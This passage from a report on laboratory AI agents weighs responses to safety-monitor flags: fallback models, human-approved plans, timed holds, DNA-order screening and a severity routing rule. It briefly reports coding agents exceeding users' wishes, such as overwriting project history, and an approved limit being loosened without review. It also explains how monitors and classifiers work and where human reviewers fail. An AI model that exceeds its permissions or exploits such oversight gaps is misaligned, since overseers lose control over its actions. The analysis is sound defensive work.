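A short formula separates the two sources of protection. Let *g* be the uplift from the fallback model as a share of the uplift from the stronger one, and let *b* be the share of hazardous requests that the fallback model's own safeguards stop. The share of harm that remains after a correct flag is then

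s = g(1 − b)

The expert exercise suggests a *g* of about 0.56, if working days saved are a fair stand-in for uplift. For a task that both models can do, *g* is close to 1.

The earlier cost formula, with the same values for the Astra flags and for a hard block, shows when a fallback is better than a block. Suppose that a block destroys 20 hours of work and a switch destroys 23 percent as much, or 4.6 hours, in line with the drop in passes on Agents' Last Exam. Suppose also that neither response needs any handling time. The fallback then has the lower expected cost if its *s* is below 0.02 + 875/L, where 0.02 is the block's own *s* and *L* is the possible loss in hours.

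| Possible loss, in hours | Highest *s* at which the fallback beats a block | Hazards its own safeguards must stop, *g* = 0.56 | Hazards its own safeguards must stop, *g* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | None | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 81% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 95% | 97% |

A fallback is better than a block when the potential loss is moderate, even if the safeguards are weak. If the potential loss is very large, the safeguards on the fallback model have to stop nearly everything a block would stop, and the model's lower capability adds little protection. Nobody has measured *s* for a real fallback.

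The value of this handoff also changes as developers replace their models. Fable's biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August, although Opus 5 had shown significant gains over its predecessor on Anthropic's chemical and biological tests. Opus 5's own biology requests do not fall back to a weaker model, and it relies on safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Because Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's, and its dual-use biology requests also fall back to Opus 5, as the second help page explains.

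Keeping Opus 5 as the fallback prevents uplift from rising with each release, but honest biologists then fall further behind users in other fields. They may also find better help elsewhere. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher asked several models how a method for removing human cells from patient samples works. Opus 5.5 refused. A molecular biologist gave Opus 5's report 75 percent, partly because it had overlooked inconsistencies in one source. The best reports from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, received 85 percent. One question graded by one person is too little evidence to rank the models. But if open-weight models overtake a fixed fallback across biology, the fallback will no longer add much uplift, and biologists will have little reason to use it.

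## Requiring a plan that a person has approved

A laboratory can also ask a person to approve or reject either the flagged step alone or a written plan for the rest of the project. Once someone has approved a plan, honest work can continue for hours without further questions. How much a plan reduces the risk depends largely on whether the reviewer notices a hazard in it. Most measurements of how well people notice such problems come from programming and medicine, and the results are not encouraging.

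### Approving each action or approving a plan

Software agents have usually asked for approval one action at a time. Claude Code, for example, originally paused by default before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The user sees the exact step but may not see what it will lead to.

The reviewer reads and approves one plan that sets the materials, quantities, instruments, budget and stopping conditions. Software compares every later step with those limits, and the agent needs new approval only if a step falls outside them.

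Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory-AI project LabOS, recommends a simple version of this. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, he would add a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This rule can exclude hazards that nobody foresaw. But it relies on the agent to detect that it has left the protocol, which an agent that has drifted from its task may fail to do. It is also hard to apply literally, because few protocols mention routine steps such as replacing a dropped pipette tip. Numerical limits that separate software can check avoid both problems.

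### A worked example with purple lemonade

Suppose a drinks company wants the purple colour of red cabbage to last longer in lemonade. A research agent proposes mixing cabbage extract with different amounts of acid and vitamin C, warming the mixtures and measuring their colour. The monitor flags the heating of an acid, so the laboratory asks for a plan. A chemist accepts these limits:

| Part of the plan | Limit |
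| --- | --- |
| Materials | Cabbage extract, water, sugar, citric acid, sodium citrate and vitamin C |
| Quantities | 1 millilitre per well, and 20 grams of any powder in total |
| Instruments | One liquid-handling robot, a plate warmer set no higher than 60°C and a plate reader |
| Budget | 288 wells, $300 and five days |
| Stopping conditions | Three repeats agree on the best recipe, the budget runs out, a plate passes 65°C or a seal lifts |

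The agent then works alone until it wants to do something outside the plan.

| Later step | Does it need a new request? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat three wells that contained air bubbles | No | The budget still has unused wells |
| Warm the next plate to 55°C instead of 45°C | No | The limit is 60°C |
| Warm a plate to 75°C to get results sooner | Yes | The temperature is above the limit |
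| Try tartaric acid, which is common in wine | Yes | The plan does not list it |
| Order a kilogram of citric acid because it is cheaper per gram | Yes | The plan allows the material but not the quantity |
| Add dilute peroxide to see whether the colour resists bleaching | Yes | It brings a new hazard and changes what goes into the waste |
| Send a plate to another group's instrument | Yes | The plan does not cover that instrument |

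The request for tartaric acid adds to the false-positive burden, since the step needs approval only because it isn't in the plan. The chemist could avoid such requests by approving a longer list of food acids in advance, but would then have to consider every acid on the list.

The monitor may also flag a step that is in the approved plan. The chemist has already considered warm citric acid, so a second flag about it needs no further review. The chemist should review a flag that raises a new concern, such as notes suggesting that the agent is working towards a different product. The software should therefore record which concerns the reviewer has resolved, and not dismiss every later flag because the plan was approved.

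Plan approval works only if the reviewer understands the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about software agents and users' files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval prompt was part of the problem. Such prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside the script.

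Robot code has the same weakness, so the chemist needs a plain description of what each well will contain, how much of each material the project will use, the highest temperature, the known hazards of the mixtures and where the waste will go. The request should also give the reason for the flag, the result of any dry run and the last point at which stopping would still prevent harm. If the agent asks to amend the plan, the software should highlight the changes from the approved version.

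### A bounded agent in Toronto

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on a real instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components. Their agent at the University of Toronto helped find the best oxidant for making an organic dye. People prepared 24 wells with reactions and four with controls, and the agent used the instrument to measure them.

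The agent drafted the plan, and a researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the wells the agent could use and a maximum number of injections (each injection measures one sample). The researcher also had to switch on a separate permission for the agent to act. The agent then chose the order of the measurements, interpreted them and repeated any that looked faulty, without asking each time. At one point it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

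The agent obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. One oxidant gave about 12 times as much product as the best of the others, and a separate analysis in the instrument maker's software supported this result. Three chemists accepted the agent's identification of the product, which the team then confirmed with a sample of the pure compound. However, each condition had only one well, so the experiment does not show how much the reactions themselves vary when repeated.

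During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission to act. The agent then posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 were duplicates or came when an instrument was in use or the queue was full. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its budget, so the campaign provides little evidence of what happens when an agent attempts something the plan forbids.

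The amount of work a plan allows can also change how an agent behaves. The team replayed the recorded data with Claude Opus 5 choosing the wells under different injection limits. With at least eight injections, the agent identified the best condition every time, typically measuring it at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But in the single replay with enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and measured the best condition at the 21st injection. A high limit may lead to unnecessary steps, although one replay is weak evidence.

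Several parts of the arrangement would need more work before a laboratory relied on it for hazardous chemistry. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new limit was entered in the campaign record without going through the approval step. This did no harm, but a safety limit could be loosened in the same way. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign, 11 of them before the researcher approved it, and did not count towards its limit.

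Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical. The software checks that a request uses an approved method and an available instrument, but not whether the experiment is dangerous. They did not test pausing the campaign for a hazard until a person decides whether to resume, and they never used the emergency stop, which blocks new requests but lets an injection already under way finish. The agent did not prepare any reactions, so its limits applied to measurements of chemistry that people had already carried out. The team suggests adding a chemical-safety agent that would assess hazards before a person approves the plan.

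### What reviewers missed in AutoLabs

*AutoLabs* compares the robot protocols that the Pacific Northwest system wrote alone with those it wrote with people's help.

An engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the five test protocols, correcting steps and calculations. But the engineer missed that the system had left out a stir command in one experiment and assigned caps to the wrong plate in another. *AutoLabs* suggests that reviewers can easily overlook such details when they are concentrating on the chemicals. A missing cap can also be a safety problem if the vial contains a volatile solvent.

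Three data scientists and software engineers tried the same tasks. They answered the system's questions but were told not to correct its mistakes. On simple and moderately difficult experiments, the protocols they produced with the system were less accurate than those it produced alone, apparently because some of their answers were unclear. The person reviewing a plan therefore needs to know the field.

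The evaluation involved one expert and one robot, and included no deliberately hazardous protocols. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments. The results still support the recommendation in *AutoLabs* that people assess the overall design while software checks details such as caps and stirring.

### Why biosafety approval does not cover every step

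Research institutions already approve some work project by project. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees review work with engineered DNA and, at many institutions, infectious material. They typically consider the organisms, procedures, containment and staff training, but do not normally see each command that a robot will execute.

*Establishment of a pediatric COVID-19 biorepository* gives an example of how long such a review can take. In March 2020, a hospital team in Massachusetts applied to collect, process and store infected samples under stricter containment. The biosafety committee, which was prioritizing COVID-19 projects, approved this one within two weeks. The ethics committee, which protects research participants, took two days.

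Ordinary reviews may take longer. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports a median of 35 days for ethics approval at 45 centres in an international survey. Just over half of the committees met once every month or two. Ethics committees examine different risks from biosafety committees, so these figures are only a rough guide to how long biosafety review takes.

The laboratory session in *La Agente Óptima* took 2 hours and 38 minutes. Even if a committee replied in two weeks, an agent running such sessions continuously could finish about 127 of them before the reply.

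A committee therefore cannot realistically approve each new step, and its approval of a project should not cover whatever the agent adds. Permission to store samples, for example, does not cover a later proposal to grow what is in them, even if the room and staff are the same. The purple lemonade would probably never go before a biosafety committee. When a committee has approved a project, its conditions can set the outer limits of the agent's plan, and a local reviewer can decide the details.

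### How often people notice a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. In the Astra example, where only 1.7 percent of flags are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 98.3 percent of the flagged actions.

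A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study through a research vendor, and during each session the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

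Anthropic published these figures while explaining why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a scientist who might be injured or ruin an experiment. The commands threatened software, so the 89 percent does not apply to hazardous chemistry. But most testers missed the danger even before they had seen many prompts, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

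Other evidence also suggests that people become less attentive. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Some of the rise in approval could reflect better code or justified trust.

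People who check results carefully can still approve actions carelessly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports from a sample that was not designed to represent all developers. A laboratory could have the same problem if a scientist checks every measurement but approves the robot script without reading it.

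Doctors have worked with automated warnings for much longer. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87 percent of alerts about drug interactions, with rates ranging from 49 to 96 percent across health systems. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, each additional alert made an override more likely, possibly because many alerts concerned drugs that patients had already tolerated.

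An override can be a sensible decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6 percent of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure, and their most common reason was that they intended to measure the pressure again. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a direct measure of fatigue or unsafe care. A laboratory can therefore treat override rates as a reason to test its reviewers, but can't use them to estimate how many hazards the reviewers will miss.

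The answer could change which response is best. The earlier comparison of logging, an approved plan and a hard block assumed that a tenth of the harm would remain after a plan review. If reviewers stop only 13.6 percent of hazards, 86.4 percent of the harm remains. With the other figures unchanged, requiring a plan never gives the lowest expected loss. Logging is best when the possible harm is up to about 1,290 hours of work, and a hard block is best above that.

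Reviewers would have to stop at least about 32 percent of hazards for the plan to be the best of the three at any size of loss. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because a plan that limits quantities or temperatures can reduce the damage even if the reviewer misses the danger. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers detect hazards in plans for research agents.

### Eight hundred hours of review

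The number of flags is a problem even if every reviewer is careful. The base-rate example produced roughly 4,780 flags in 100,000 actions. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks for one person. If the reviewer recognised all 83 real hazards, each would take nearly 10 hours of review to find. At the testers' detection rate of 13.6 percent, the reviewer would find about 11, or one about every 70 hours.

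A plan can save much of this time, but only if the project is long enough. Suppose that reading a plan takes an hour and that, once it is approved, no later flags need review. At the same flag rate, a project would need about 126 actions before reviewing its flags one by one also took an hour. A run of 50 actions would raise two or three flags, which would take about 24 minutes to review, so writing and approving a plan would add work. A campaign with 465 tool calls, like the one in Toronto, would raise about 22 flags, which would take 3.7 hours to review.

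The break-even point also depends on how many flags the plan resolves. It rises to about 140 actions if a tenth of the flags still need individual review. Reusing a plan for similar projects lowers the break-even point, but each reuse makes it more likely that the plan no longer fits the work.

### Better decisions, or broader permission

The main argument for plans is that people make fewer decisions and have more information for each one. Some evidence suggests that people also take plans more seriously. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. However, a programmer may reject a plan because it doesn't fit the task or uses a method they dislike, so the 39 percent is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they find hazards in them.

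Plans also suit what many users want from an agent. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. An approved plan can set clear limits and help make actions visible, but it cannot make a chemical reaction reversible.

People may approve overly broad plans to avoid further questions. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules effectively allow any code to run. A laboratory plan that permits "standard reagents at suitable temperatures" would similarly produce few requests for approval because it excludes very little.

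Automated reviewers can also misread vague permission. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which a coding agent had exceeded its user's wishes, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A model that checks laboratory steps against a loosely worded plan could make the same mistake, but a simple program can reliably enforce a temperature limit of 60°C.

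In both Claude Code and the Toronto campaign, the person using the agent approved the plan. That person may notice that the agent has drifted from the goal, but a malicious user would approve a dangerous plan. If the flag suggests misuse, someone independent of the project has to review the plan, which takes longer and may expose unpublished ideas.

Even a precise plan can go out of date if a result requires a new material, a supplier changes a concentration or the laboratory replaces a heater. The plan should have an expiry date, and software should stop the agent when the equipment or materials no longer match those the reviewer approved. Researchers also need a quick way to request amendments, or they will work around the process, as happened in Toronto. Since several small amendments can add up to a different experiment, the reviewer should compare each new version with the original plan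 as well as the previous one.

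## Holding the action for a set time

The last of the five responses is to hold the flagged action for a set time. A hold reduces risk only if something happens during it, such as a second automated check, a review by a person, an answer from the scientist or a decision to cancel. If none of these happens during an 8-hour hold, the robot starts the same reaction eight hours later.

### How much an 8-hour hold can prevent

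In the logging example, a reviewer who recognised 80 percent of hazards but took four hours on average left about 0.97 of the harm from a reaction due in ten minutes. An 8-hour hold moves the start to 8 hours and 10 minutes after the flag. The same review-time formula then gives

s = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − e^(−8.17/4)) ≈ 0.30

Lengthening the hold has diminishing returns. A 16-hour hold lowers *s* to about 0.21, and a 24-hour hold lowers it to about 0.20, the lowest this reviewer can bring it.

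The improvement is largest for information. If the laboratory keeps a dangerous result off the user's screen until the review is complete, *s* falls from 1 to 0.20.

Holds also add up over a long project. At the error rates in the Astra example, a 50-step run in which every step was hazardous would trigger about 41 holds. At eight hours each, that is nearly two weeks of waiting, compared with about 19 hours for a harmless 50-step run. Few malicious projects would be hazardous at every step, so the actual difference would be smaller. The extra time also helps only if someone uses it to look at the project.

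### Pauses of a few seconds in GPT-6 Astra

A hold can be very short if the check is automated. GPT-6 Astra has activation classifiers, which read the model's internal states (the numbers it computes while producing text) instead of the text itself. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses the output when the classifiers detect signs that the model may be about to write something harmful. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the response. Otherwise, the output resumes.

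OpenAI first used this arrangement with its GPT-5.6 models. It has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* presents the classifiers mainly as a defence against cyber abuse, so their use at OpenAI provides little evidence of how well they work in biology.

The pause feeds into OpenAI's two-stage misuse monitor, which scans all of Astra's conversations. The first stage uses fast classifiers, some of which analyze the text while others analyze the model's internal states. If any classifier flags the content, a slower reasoning model in the second stage compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if it matches a high-risk type.

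This division lets most conversations skip the slow check. But the first tier flags conversations by topic rather than by danger, so an honest biologist's conversations will reach the second tier far more often than a lawyer's or a programmer's. The monitor also blocks some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting certain virus experiments, although organisations vetted by OpenAI can get narrower restrictions.

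Users have complained about the waiting. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a diabetes researcher writes that Astra "gives it a little extra thought" at every turn and blames a slow second classifier. Another user left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working overnight before a deadline in August, but it stopped with a biology warning. These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, and users cannot see which part of a system is causing a delay. The overnight job was also blocked rather than held, but it still shows that a stop can waste a whole night if nobody is there to respond.

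Pauses of a few seconds would probably disrupt a research agent less than a person. If each check took five seconds (an invented figure), pausing at every language model call would have lengthened the *La Agente Óptima* session by about 12 minutes, or 8 percent.

The same design could stop a command to a robot, because the model writes the command as text before the harness sends it. However, a laboratory that uses a company's model through the API normally cannot access the model's internal states, so it could not add its own activation classifiers. Classifiers trained on harmful content may also miss physical faults.

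### Holds of hours or days on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have used longer holds for more than a decade. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the supplier compares the ordered sequence with lists of sequences from pathogens and toxins, passes any match to a person, and sometimes asks the customer for a further declaration. The US health department's *SynNA Guidance 2023* (2023) recommends that suppliers verify that an order is legitimate when they find a sequence of concern. Gammack, whose own company screens such orders, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

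This hold works because the reviewer has specific questions to answer. For example, the brewers' agent might order the piece of DNA that makes yeast glow under stress, and part of it might resemble a listed sequence. The reviewer first asks what the matching part does and whether it also occurs in harmless organisms. If the answers don't settle the matter, the reviewer contacts the brewery. A scientist there, not the agent, should reply, because the agent could convincingly describe a purpose that nobody has checked.

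The hold may not delay the brewers, because they need the DNA only for a later round of experiments and the agent can run the first round while the order waits. If they need the DNA in ten days and the supplier normally delivers in six, a hold of up to four days causes no delay. The harness should tell the agent that the order is pending. Otherwise, the agent may assume the order failed and submit it again, which would give the reviewer a second case.

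Suppliers seem to publish few figures on how many orders they flag, how long they take to clear them, what each case costs or how many they refuse. Gammack writes only that screening is costly, delays some orders and "occasionally" means turning revenue away, which suggests that refusals are rare.

More is known about why human review is expensive. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes screening at Twist Bioscience, a large supplier. Screening produced many false positives, and interpreting the matches generally required someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics. Checks on new customers also needed a lot of manual review, while competition forced the company to deliver quickly. This account is seven years old, but *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly contrasts fairly cheap screening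 tools with human review that requires highly skilled labour. Language models may take over some of the search for information about customers, leaving specialists more time for the decision.

Staffing can also determine how long an order waits. Battelle's *What Makes Biosecurity Sequence Screening Difficult?* points out that ambiguous matches take more time and expertise, and that a company with irregular orders may not be able to afford a full-time screening specialist. Battelle sells screening services, so it has an interest in this argument, but a laboratory with a few research agents would face the same problem because its reviewers would have little to do on some days and too much on others.

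The supplier could shorten the wait for honest customers by making the DNA during the review and holding only the parcel. But it would sometimes pay for DNA it could not sell, and it would have created the material it was worried about. Holding the order before manufacture avoids both problems.

DNA orders are unusually well suited to a hold because the supplier is independent of the customer and can inspect the sequence, and nothing physical happens until the supplier agrees. A reviewer judging a single robot command during an experiment has none of these advantages.

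### The rules for DNA orders in late 2026

Until recently, most of this screening in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

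Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. A researcher who violates the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

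Screening services will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. This could add to the burden of false positives, because a scientist whose harmless order resembles something on the list may end up in a federal report as well as having to wait for the DNA.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless a verified screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is the closest existing rule to a hold on a research agent's equipment. Because it applies to the machine, it covers jobs submitted by either a person or an agent.

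It is uncertain whether enough people will be available to do the checking. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the new US policy on synthetic DNA to create a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University says NIST has much to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, includes both comments.

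The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories or to machines already in use. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which has not become law, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write security regulations for DNA and RNA synthesis. Gammack supports the bill and prefers it to separate state laws such as one proposed in California. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep access to the American market.

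### What happens at the bench during a delay

A hold doesn't change an order waiting on a server, but it usually changes an experiment in progress. Yeast in a rich medium can double about every 90 minutes, so it can increase fortyfold in eight hours if the food lasts. When the food runs low, the cells stop growing and generally become better at surviving stress. If the brewers add acid after such a hold, they are testing different cells from the ones they planned to test.

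A hold can also bias an experiment. Suppose the monitor flags only the plates with the highest doses of acid, and the laboratory lets the others proceed. The flagged plates then contain older cells, so the brewers may mistake an effect of age for an effect of acid. To keep the comparison fair, the laboratory would have to hold the control plates for the same time.

Reagents can also change during a hold. Many enzymes lose activity when they stay warm, and water evaporates from unsealed wells, concentrating whatever remains. In the purple lemonade project, vitamin C reacts with oxygen in the air. If the robot mixes the ingredients and then waits overnight before the first measurement, some of the vitamin C will be gone.

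Interrupting some chemical reactions can be dangerous as well as spoil the result. In *Safe-SDL*, for example, the agent adds a catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. If a hold stops the pump after 15 minutes but leaves the stirrer and cooling on, the reaction may die down safely. If the hold switches everything off, heat can build up, and unreacted material can collect in one part of the vessel and react all at once when the stirrer restarts. Finishing the addition may be safer than stopping halfway, unless the finished mixture is itself the hazard.

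The earlier formula shows how much the timing of a hold matters. Suppose a review takes three minutes of work and an 8-hour hold at a convenient point sets a benign project back by one hour of a scientist's time. At the Astra flag rates, holding the reaction has a lower expected loss than logging it once the possible loss exceeds about 86 hours of work. If the hold instead ruins the experiment and destroys 20 hours of work, the threshold rises to about 1,700 hours. In that case, a hard block is always better than the hold, because it destroys no more legitimate work and lets through much less harm.

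### Safe holding states

A safe holding state is a condition in which the materials and equipment can wait for a known time without becoming more dangerous, and from which the work can resume. Laboratories already use similar pauses for convenience. The instructions for many commercial kits mark safe stopping points, and PCR machines often finish by keeping the copied DNA cold until somebody collects it. These pauses are meant to protect the sample, so a laboratory still has to check that they are safe for people and equipment.

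The table shows where the yeast project and the catalyst reaction could wait.

| Point in the work | Safe holding state | What limits the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before ordering | An unsent order | The project's deadline |
| After delivery | An unopened parcel in the right storage conditions | The expiry date |
| Before the robot's first transfer | A paused script, with the reagents still in storage | The project's deadline |
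| After filling the plate, before adding yeast | A sealed plate in a refrigerator | Evaporation and contamination |
| While the yeast is growing | None that preserves the measurement | Growth continues, and cooling changes the cells |
| While adding the catalyst | Sometimes, with the pump off and the stirrer and cooling on | The stability of the mixture |
| After the last measurement | Data in a restricted file | The project's deadline |

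Each hold state needs a time limit based on the actual materials, and sensors to confirm that the equipment has reached that state. "Pause the robot" is too vague an instruction, because the software may first have to discard a used pipette tip, seal the plate, move the arm clear of the incubator and close the door.

Some stretches of a protocol cannot be paused safely. The laboratory should review such a stretch as a whole and place the hold just before it begins. For the yeast plate, it would check the acid doses, the growth period and the measurements before the robot adds any cells. For the reaction, it would check the entire addition before the pump starts.

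New evidence can still trigger a flag in the middle of a stretch, for example if the temperature rises faster than the simulation predicted. There may be no time to ask anyone, so the laboratory has to decide in advance whether the equipment should continue to the next safe state or carry out an emergency procedure, such as extra cooling. It should decide this separately for each stretch, because the right choice for a plate of yeast could be wrong for a hot reactor.

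### Fixed and conditional holds when reviewers fall behind

A fixed hold ends after a set time, whether or not anyone has looked at the action, while a conditional hold ends when a particular check is complete. Astra's pause is conditional because the output resumes only after the second check has cleared it. The follow-up on a DNA order is also conditional.

If reviewers keep up, a conditional hold causes less delay and leaves less harm than the fixed 8-hour hold. With a mean review time of four hours, the conditional hold delays the reaction by four hours on average and leaves 20% of the harm. The fixed hold delays every action by eight hours and leaves 30%.

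As reviews slow down, a fixed hold releases more actions that nobody has read, whereas a conditional hold makes honest researchers wait longer. A laboratory can limit that wait by cancelling any action not reviewed within eight hours, but then it loses legitimate work. The table compares the three arrangements for the same reaction, on the assumption that reviewers never reject a legitimate action.

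| Mean review time | Fixed 8-hour hold: share of harm that remains | Conditional hold: mean wait | Cancellation after 8 hours: legitimate actions lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.20 | 1 hour | Under 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 0.30 | 4 hours | 14% |
| 24 hours | 0.77 | 24 hours | 72% |
| 72 hours | 0.91 | 72 hours | 89% |

With a conditional hold, 0.20 of the harm remains in every row. This is true only if reviewers stay as careful when they are busy, which the evidence on their attention gives little reason to expect. If pressure halved the share of hazards they recognise, 0.60 of the harm would remain.

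Review times can also rise suddenly. Suppose one reviewer can handle *c* flags an hour and *a* flags arrive each hour. In the simplest queueing model, where flags arrive at random and review times vary, the mean time from a flag to a finished review is 1/(c − a) hours. A reviewer who averages three minutes per flag can handle 20 an hour. At 19 flags an hour, the mean time is one hour. At 19.75, only 4 percent more, it is four hours. At 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing. A small change to the monitor or one extra agent could therefore turn a short conditional hold into an indefinite one, so a laboratory needs spare reviewing capacity even if its reviewers seem to be keeping up.

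A fixed 8-hour hold that begins at 10 p.m. ends at 6 a.m., probably before any reviewer has arrived. Counting only staffed hours toward the hold would prevent this, but the materials would still age overnight. If the safe holding state lasts for less time than the review is likely to take, the agent should not start that part of the experiment until a reviewer is available.

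## Matching the response to the action

The value of a hold depends on the check made during it, and each of the other responses also fails on some kinds of action. A laboratory therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule needs four inputs: how bad the outcome would be if the flag is right, how likely the flag is to be right, how much time remains before the irreversible step, and what the laboratory knows about the user and the site of the work.

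### A routing rule with four inputs

One severity scale proposed for self-driving laboratories has four levels: 0 for harmless operation, 1 for low risk, 2 for elevated risk and 3 for a high-risk hazard. Software sends any low-confidence safety prediction to review before the agent can act on it. The same proposal would limit an agent's first physical tests to levels 0 and 1, such as spending a day or two finding the best way to dissolve a harmless compound in water.

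The scale assumes that hazards from different fields can be ranked together, which is doubtful. The dangers of an infectious organism and of heavy-metal waste have no common unit, so a laboratory would need written examples of each level for each kind of work. The rating should also reflect what the agent has permission to do. A weak model that can order chemicals and run a reactor may deserve a higher rating than a strong model that can only write reports.

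Confidence is harder to judge. At the error rates in the Astra example, only 1.7 percent of flags are correct, so an unconfirmed flag rarely justifies a block. Suppose a second check confirms 80 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. Of the 4,778 flags in that example, it would confirm about 301, of which 66 (22 percent) would be correct. The laboratory could treat confirmed flags as credible and the others as doubtful. Doubtful flags would still need a response, because they would include about 17 of the 83 hazards the monitor caught.

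Severity and confidence together give a starting point:

| Severity if the flag is right | Doubtful flag | Credible flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, harmless | Log and continue | Log and continue |
| 1, low risk | Log and continue | Simulate a physical step; send a question to the fallback model |
| 2, elevated risk | Hold until a simulation or a reviewer clears the step | Hold until a person approves a plan with tighter limits |
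| 3, high risk | Hold until an independent person decides, and cancel if nobody does | Hard block |

Whether the agent has to stop during a check depends on how soon the action will take effect. If reviewers will reach an order before it ships, the agent can keep working after placing it. If a reaction is due within minutes, the hold has to begin at the last point before the robot's first transfer where the experiment can safely wait. If a result would be dangerous, the check has to happen before it appears on the user's screen, and preferably before the computation runs.

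Knowing who the user is helps mainly with misuse. Chan and colleagues argue that the risk from biological AI depends on users' expertise, intent and access to materials as well as on the model. A lone user gains mostly information and help with troubleshooting, whereas an organised group can pool its skills and equipment to act on that information. At levels 1 and 2, a laboratory might therefore release a dual-use answer to a verified user and review it later, but if the user is unverified, hold the answer or pass the question to the fallback model. The response to a physical fault should be just as strict for a verified user, because a flammable solvent next to a heater is equally dangerous whoever put it there.

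If vetting cut the base rate of hazardous actions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 1.7 percent to about 0.2 percent. Under the earlier formula, an approved plan would then be better than logging only if the possible loss exceeded about 3,500 hours of work, up from about 353. These changes apply only to the kinds of hazard that vetting makes rarer.

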